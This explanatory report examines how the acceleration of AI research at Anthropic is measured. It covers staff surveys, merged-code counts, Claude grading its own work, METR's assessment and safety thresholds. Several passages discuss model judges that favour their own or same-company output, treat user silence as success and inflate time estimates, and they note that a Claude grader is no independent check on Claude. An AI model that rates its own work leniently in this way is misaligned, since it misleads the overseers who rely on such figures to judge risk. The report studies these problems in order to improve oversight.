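| August 2026 | Claude's ratings of research and development work | Claude led 26% of it |
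| October 2025 to October 2026 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores | Models improved 1.9 times as fast as before |

None of these measures has a control group of people working without AI, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Three surveys of staff

In the August 2025 survey, staff estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 50%, compared with 20% a year earlier. Both figures come from the same survey, so the increase depends partly on how well people remembered the previous year. For most types of task, staff reported spending slightly less time but producing much more. Anthropic couldn't tell what they did with the time they saved.

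Some people said they spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to debug and clean up its code or because they persisted with tasks they would once have given up on. At the other extreme, 14% said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

Anthropic says the 50% reported in its survey roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This is weak evidence for the 50%, because merged pull requests are a poor measure of finished work and the survey also included researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but suggests that its own staff have learned which tasks to give Claude. That may be true, though METR's developers could also choose when to use AI.

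The survey for Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 participants. They estimated increases of 30% to 700%, or factors of 1.3 to 8. The median was 100% and the mean was 152%, or about 115% without the highest answer. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the overall speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. Amodei and the staff could both have been right, because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do if they all have to wait for the same training runs.

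The March 2026 poll was larger and used a better question. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 130 employees from its research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, with what they would have produced without any AI. They were asked to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the effect of task substitution. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

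People may have understood "output" in different ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward interpretation, that Claude is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely and gives a guess of about 1.55 times. But an employee whose current tasks would take four times as long without Claude could also honestly answer "four", even if Claude gave a much smaller speedup on the tasks they did before they had it.

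### A safety argument based on low gains

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including a staff survey about using the model, presumably the one with 16 participants.

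In its May 2026 review, METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as negative.

If nobody in a random sample of 16 says that a model could replace a researcher, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who think so extends to about 21%. With one answer missing, it extends only slightly further, to 22%. But the person who didn't answer might have been the one who had seen the model do the most, and a single "yes" would have meant the result was no longer unanimous.

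If staff overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's study did, then a survey could serve as an upper limit, and low reported gains would be reassuring. But surveys can also miss real gains. If the only question is whether the model can replace a researcher, someone who works three times as fast with it will answer "no". METR similarly criticized the whole argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

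Underestimates are more dangerous, since Anthropic could pass its threshold without noticing. But overestimates could lead the company to impose burdensome safeguards too early, or to start discounting what staff say and later dismiss a real acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone.

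### Asking better questions

The gap between speed and value in METR's early-2026 survey of 349 technical workers, a factor of 3 compared with 1.4 to 2, shows how much the wording matters. METR asked about value in three ways:

- How long would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of yourself, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
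- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

Even carefully worded questions about value are hard to answer consistently. METR designed the first and last questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. It also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people lose time coordinating, but found no clear sign that they were higher.

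On one of the value questions in METR's survey, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll is much higher, though Anthropic's staff had a newer model and may have been thinking of speed rather than value. METR's sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff were much more likely to take part. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

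METR advises AI companies to define exactly what they want to measure and to ask about value instead of speed. It suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys had been thinking of the tasks they do now, many of which they wouldn't have done without AI. The March poll's wording reduces this problem but may not remove it, because people can also add less valuable tasks within the same project.

METR also recommends using larger samples and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work. Managers don't have a control group either, but they can see whether faster coding leads to finished projects. In its review of the February risk report, METR asked for more answer options and for other evidence that would reveal an acceleration earlier.

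The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from faster work. It also suggests asking employers, and then actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. Surveying the same people repeatedly would also let researchers compare respondents' forecasts with their later reports.

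### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Some of the extra work was useful but would never have happened without Claude. In April, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Even if that estimate is accurate, the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

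METR researcher Kwa calculated what eight times as much code would imply for research as a whole. In the simplest version, AI speeds up only coding, the new code is as good as the old, and researchers divide their time sensibly:

gain in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If coding took up half of their time, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The same formula gives a gain below 2 if coding took up less than a third.

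Another assumption turns out to matter much less. Kwa varied σ, the ease of substitution between coding and other work. With half the time spent on coding before AI, the results were:

| σ | Speedup factor per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding enormously more productive, which frees most of their time for other work. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out. Kwa points out that this is partly a coincidence, because they cancel most closely when output has grown about 7.4 times.

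The assumption that the new code is as good as the old is harder to defend. Kwa estimates from METR's early-2025 trial that developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for their tasks (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code now uses 1.8 times as many lines as before for the same work, the real increase in code output is about 4.4 times and the gain in research output is about 2.1 times. That gain could fall slightly below 2 if AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

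People may also write code that hardly helps their research, or spend more time coding because they enjoy it. Kwa's colleagues at METR built a tool that nobody would have written by hand, which diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents at Anthropic was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but some colleagues disagree.

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. This argument is reasonable but not decisive because, as Kwa acknowledges, people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make the code even longer.

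### Claude as the judge of its own contribution

Anthropic has also used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. A session counted as successful if Claude had clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In another test, Claude models suggested the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic notes that this isn't a fair comparison of human and model judgment, because the test only used moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

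In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader estimate of how much of its research and development Claude does. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organized them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
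3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work with no human involvement.

By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. When AI leads a task, it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

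A separate grader model can catch some mistakes, but it isn't an independent check, because it is also a Claude model and relies on what the other Claude found. Models can be biased when they judge their own work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company to monitor figures like these. These evaluators could regrade a random sample of tasks and ask the people involved how much of the work they did themselves.

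The list of tasks may also exaggerate Claude's share. It comes from July 2026, when staff had already added work that Claude made cheap.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it is not a speedup. Suppose it refers to hours of work before AI, Claude now does all of that work with no human time, and everything else takes as long as before. The speedup factor would then be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. But people also use Claude for most of the remaining work, which could raise the factor, and they have to supervise the work Claude leads, which lowers it.

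### METR's November 2026 assessment

METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of how fast its employees worked. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees there. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

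The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
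| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The earlier period began in March 2024. Anthropic's models later improved at 1.9 times the pace of that period. Overall, METR judges that they were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may understate how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make Anthropic's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case Anthropic's own scores might be the better guide.

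Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. The public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal models make that explanation much less likely.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the increase. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

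Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it says the redactions were meant to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material, but it says much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

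### Why twice the progress is not twice the speed

A pace of 1.9 describes how fast benchmark scores rise from one model to the next. It doesn't mean that tasks at Anthropic take 47% less time, as a speedup factor of 1.9 would. The scores depend on training compute and experiments as well as people's work, and AI can speed up that work without providing more chips.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses this to argue that AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

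1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need compute to test new methods. If their work and the compute for experiments matter equally, the speedup in their work has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
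3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary speedup may have grown to about 10.

These speedups apply to everything researchers do, so a tenfold speedup means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Making only coding ten times faster would not achieve this, and neither would having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

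Cotra notes that the result fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate a speedup of about 12 from the company's internal models. This agreement is weak support. Staff have reasons to overestimate their gains, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on assumptions about how much people and compute each contribute. Other calculations give very different answers:

| Source | Speedup in researchers' work needed to double AI progress |
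|---|---|
| Kwa, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, about 10 later |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 |

The last row comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research doubts this, and thinks that making all of researchers' work 40 times faster would far more than double progress. The disagreement may be partly about what staff meant by a fourfold gain.

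This also helps explain why Anthropic's official estimates seemed low compared with its code counts. The same system card put AI's effect well short of doubling the speed of the company's overall progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's gain of 2.8 in research output per person would make overall progress only 1.77 times as fast. The two estimates are compatible in principle, although 1.77 is closer to 2 than "well short" suggests.

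### How close Anthropic was to its threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was less reassuring than the system card. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company now said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

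These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. But the wording matters when the threshold is exactly 2, because "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds as if the threshold is still a safe distance away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

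By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. AI's estimated contribution of about 1.7 doesn't settle the question, because the policy requires only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI helped much, while METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months.

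## Why model estimates and measured effects differ

The most direct test of a model judge would be to have it estimate the time saved on the tasks in a randomized trial and compare its estimate with the trial's result. No published study appears to have done this. METR listed this as a next step in February 2026, when Deng published the transcript study.

METR has published data from its trials, but a model would need more than that to estimate the time saved. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) describes a copy of the early-2025 data. The copy includes the forecasts and recorded times for all 246 tasks, with ID numbers for the tasks and developers, but no task descriptions for a model to read. The developers worked on open-source projects, so most of the descriptions are probably public. But linking them to the times could identify the developers, so METR might need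 their permission.

Given the task descriptions, a model could estimate how long each task would take without AI. Comparing its estimates with the actual times for the 110 tasks that developers did without AI would directly measure its error. The 136 tasks where AI was allowed could test only the average saving, because nobody also did them without AI. The trial was precise enough to rule out an average saving of 80%, but not to distinguish a 5% slowdown from a 35% one. Researchers could also check whether AI helped more on the tasks where the model predicted larger savings, as TFD did with the developers' forecasts in METR's second study. However, a recent model's training data might include the trial's result, or even the finished code.

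The closest existing work, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), avoids that problem by using only results that came out after the models' training data ended. Models forecast the effects in economic studies, mostly randomized trials, from the studies' plans. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 from always guessing the average effect in the other studies. The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. For five of the six, the range meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

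This is encouraging, but it doesn't validate a model judge. Vivalt's models forecast an average effect from a detailed study plan, whereas a judge has to estimate how long one piece of work would have taken. The sample includes several trials of AI assistance, such as one on drafting patents, but the main results pool them with studies of unrelated subjects such as school phone bans and HIV medication.

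### How large the errors would have to be

A simple formula shows how errors in the two times would change an estimated saving:

true time saved = 1 − (A + v) ÷ (B ÷ k)

- A is the time with AI that appears in the record, in minutes.
- v is the time the person spends on the task outside the record.
- B is the model's estimate of the time without AI.
- k is the factor by which B is too high.

Anthropic's average task would take an estimated 1.4 hours without AI, so B is 84 minutes. An 80% saving makes A about 17 minutes. The values of k and v below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for Claude's conversations.

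| Time outside the record (v) | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 80% | 70% | 60% | 39% |
| 15 minutes | 62% | 43% | 24% | −14% |
| 25 minutes | 50% | 25% | 0% | −50% |

Either error alone would have to be very large to eliminate the saving. k would have to be nearly 5 if there were no outside work, or the user would have to spend another 67 minutes on the task if B were correct. But the two errors multiply. If k is 2, the speedup factor halves from 4.9 to 2.5, and another 15 minutes of work nearly halves it again, to 1.3.

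A k of 2 is plausible for coding, given how much Deng's judge differed from people's estimates and how much Epoch AI's three judges differed from one another. Neither comparison provides much evidence about legal questions or lesson plans.

Outside work is harder to quantify. A may already include some of v, because Anthropic told Claude to count time spent carrying out suggestions elsewhere. If Claude had already counted 5 of the 15 extra minutes, the saving with k = 2 would be 36%, not 24%.

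Medical scribe software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, can shift work to hours that a measure of time saved leaves out. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a study of 99 healthcare providers in which documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. But the time they spent on records after hours rose significantly, so the first figure alone overstates the saving.

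### What pushes a model's estimate up

Researchers suspect that model judges have several biases, but have shown only some of them for estimates of time. The clearest is treating a user's silence as a sign of success. Deng's judge did this even though its instructions included an example in which an agent fails, the user leaves without comment, and the correct estimate is 0 minutes. The judge may have missed some failures because it read the code changes but only summaries of the agent's other actions.

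If a share *f* of the estimated hours belongs to work that failed, k is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). This makes k 1.25 if a fifth of the hours belong to failed work, and 2 if half do. The November study counted failed tasks in full. If the 67% success rate from Anthropic's January report also applied to that study, and failed tasks were as long as the others, failures alone would make k about 1.5 and reduce the saving from 80% to 70%.

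*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that the estimator has just seen. Prompts for time estimates contain many such numbers. Anthropic gave 0.5 hours as a format example for a short task, and 0.3, 1.6 and 15 hours for the software tickets. Epoch AI's examples were 0.3, 2.5, 14 and 40 hours. These numbers are meant to illustrate the format, but they may also suggest what a normal answer is.

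It is unclear how much the examples in a prompt affect the estimates. Epoch AI's three judges were given the same examples and still gave very different times, so the examples don't determine the answer, though they could shift all three judges in the same direction. Liu and colleagues included reference points in all their prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so there are no estimates without them for comparison. Claude ranked the software tickets slightly less accurately when given ten examples with true durations, which is consistent with anchoring but could easily be chance.

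The stronger evidence concerns other kinds of judgment. Lijo cites an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which model judges that had seen an earlier score stayed close to it, even when warned to disregard it. Lijo also cites research on code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which misleading descriptions caused models to miss problems. Removing the descriptions solved this, but warning the models about them did not. If time estimates work the same way, researchers should delete remarks such as "this would take me a week" from a transcript before a judge reads it.

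A method can also favor high savings if it tries them first. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) generated test questions by having GPT-5-mini play a worker in an interview about time savings. The procedure starts with the largest possible saving, looks for a question that would justify it, and moves to a smaller saving only if it finds none. Wan and colleagues added further checks because a model's mistake could produce a high saving.

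They also simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated that models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. A model simulates the worker and estimates both how long each step takes without AI and how much time AI saves, so an error in how the model represents the job can affect all three.

Model judges may also favor their own output or that of other models from the same company. This would raise time estimates if a judge counted its own faulty work as successful, or mistook a long answer for many hours' work. But this bias can't explain all the overestimates. Claude overestimated the times for software tickets it hadn't helped with, and Deng's judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, overestimated the time for work people had done with Anthropic's Claude Code.

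Earlier research found that models judging whether code succeeded overrated code written by copies of themselves. This doesn't establish favoritism, because a model that was equally lenient towards all code would do the same. To isolate favoritism, researchers would need models from several companies to estimate times for the same set of work, including work by each company's models. Epoch AI's study used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges, but all the code came from OpenAI's project.

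A judge might also rely too heavily on what the user says. If a user writes that Claude saved them a whole day and the judge bases its estimate on that claim, the estimate will repeat any error in it. Users are often wrong about the time they save. In a study of 252 physicians using AI scribes, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but their impressions had no overall association with the measured changes.

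Deng's judge was designed to count a user's approval as a sign of success. Approval is a sensible way to judge whether someone accepted the work, but it doesn't show that the work was good. Neither Deng's comparison with staff estimates nor Anthropic's test with reworded prompts shows how much a user's opinion affects the estimated hours. Researchers could easily test this by adding one enthusiastic sentence from the user to a transcript and running the judge again.

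### When a bias changes over time

A constant bias has little effect on a trend in speedup factors, just as with time horizons. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds that a model judge's error can depend on which version of an agent it is judging. The study covers judgments of whether agents' work succeeded, not estimates of how long the work would take people. It recommends checking some of the comparisons against known answers and using the judge mainly to decide which ones to check.

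The same problem could arise with time estimates. Suppose AI doubles a person's speed in both 2025 and 2026, but the newer model writes longer and more polished answers. If this raises k from 1.5 to 2, the estimated speedup factor rises from 3 to 4 even though the actual speedup is unchanged. Researchers who track time saved from one report to the next would therefore need to recheck the judge for each new model.

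A different approach is to use only a model's rankings and get the size of the estimates from elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, did this to estimate what share of their time workers in US occupations spend on each task:

1. Government surveys show how often workers do the task.
2. A model decides which of two tasks takes longer each time a worker does it.
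3. A calculation finds durations that fit these rankings and add up to a normal working day.

A model that doubled its time estimate for every task would not distort the results here, because the length of the working day fixes the total. Ranking the tasks wrongly by duration would still cause errors. Measuring tasks by the time they take can give very different results from counting them. AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks according to an earlier method, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's time.

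Anthropic's growth calculation relied on Claude's direct estimates of such time shares. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that Anthropic had checked these estimates only for consistency between different prompts. But their own method wouldn't work for a single conversation with Claude, because no fixed total limits how long the task could have taken.

### Who reports the savings

Anthropic sells the product whose benefits it estimates, and it uses its own model to make the estimates. This is a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong. Anthropic disclosed that Claude tends to overestimate task times, and it listed trials that found much smaller savings, including one that found a slowdown.

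The incentive may have more influence on which number a company promotes. Microsoft advertised its DAX Copilot scribe as saving 5 minutes per patient visit. Providers in the study of 99 also used DAX, and saved about 46 seconds per patient. They had spent only 5.3 minutes on documentation before using it, so saving 5 minutes would have almost eliminated that work. The two figures come from different settings, but a buyer who saw only the first would have expected far too much. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval similarly led with the model's speed alone, while the paper reported much smaller speedups when the work was reviewed.

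Anthropic has an incentive to report large estimates of how much Claude helps customers, which are good advertising, but less incentive to report large estimates of how much Claude speeds up its own research, since these could bring the company closer to its safety threshold. Independent evaluators also choose what to emphasize, as METR did with its slowdown result.

Outsiders can check some of these claims using published data, as Lijo did with METR's first trial. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% saving this way, because the conversations are private. But Anthropic has published its prompts, and Wan and colleagues collected about 4.5 million conversations from public datasets. Researchers could run the prompts on some of those conversations, using models from several companies as judges. This would show how much the estimated saving depends on the judge, though not which judge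 is right, since nobody recorded how long the users worked.

Anthropic has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and received aggregate results. A group with that access could check Claude's estimates against users' active time in chat, which would test A but not v. To test v, researchers would have to ask users what they did with the answer, preferably within a day or two, and have some of them record their time.

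Epoch AI could study the Codex project without permission because its code is public. But the code doesn't show how long the engineers worked, so Epoch AI had to use the dates of their commits to spread the estimated hours over days.

### Errors that hide savings in trials

Not all the error is on the side of the model estimates. In METR's second study, selection probably made the measured saving too small.

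Trials that allow only one task at a time can also understate savings. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and with an agent takes 20 minutes of attention and 40 minutes of waiting. If the waiting counts as time spent on the task, the agent saves no time. But a developer who can work on a second task while the first agent runs might finish both in little more than an hour. In METR's first trial, waiting took about 4% of working time, so this error was probably small. It becomes larger as agents work for longer without help, and Deng suggests letting people work on several tasks at once in future trials.

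Results also go out of date. At the rate of progress Merali found, task times would have fallen by about 14% in the roughly 21 months since METR's first trial, enough to shrink a 19% slowdown to about 3%. This estimate is rough because Merali's participants weren't programming and had only a chat window. Coding agents have changed much more than that since early 2025.

A trial that measures only time can also miss improvements in the work. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, but their clinical reasoning scores rose by 6.5%. Whether the better reasoning was worth the extra time depends on how much a mistake would have harmed the patient.

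Finally, people who are allowed to use AI don't use it for every task, so the average effect of allowing it is smaller than the effect of using it, whether that effect is a saving or a slowdown.

### The main cases compared

| Case | What was estimated | What it was checked against | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 100,000 conversations | Time without AI and time with AI | Recorded times for software tickets, for time without AI only | Saving too high |
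| Anthropic, time shares for occupations | Hours a week on each task | Claude's answers to reworded prompts | Unknown |
| METR, coding transcripts | Time without AI | 34 estimates by staff | Too long |
| Epoch AI, Codex project | Time without AI | Agreement between three models | Too high as a measure of time saved |
| Liu and colleagues, hacking puzzles | An expert's time | The fastest team's time | Too long, though the comparison exaggerates it |
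| Garikaparthi, GPT-5 and GPT-4o | The model's own running time | Measured running time | Too long, so AI looks less useful |
| Barkan and colleagues, coding tasks | The model's chance of success | Actual results | Too high, so AI looks more useful |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 with review | Speedup factor | No trial, only a calculation from average times | Too low if repairs are quick, too high if reviewers miss errors |
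| METR, developers in the first trial | Their own time saved | The randomized trial | Too high |
| METR, second trial | Time saved, by measurement | No independent measure | Probably too low |
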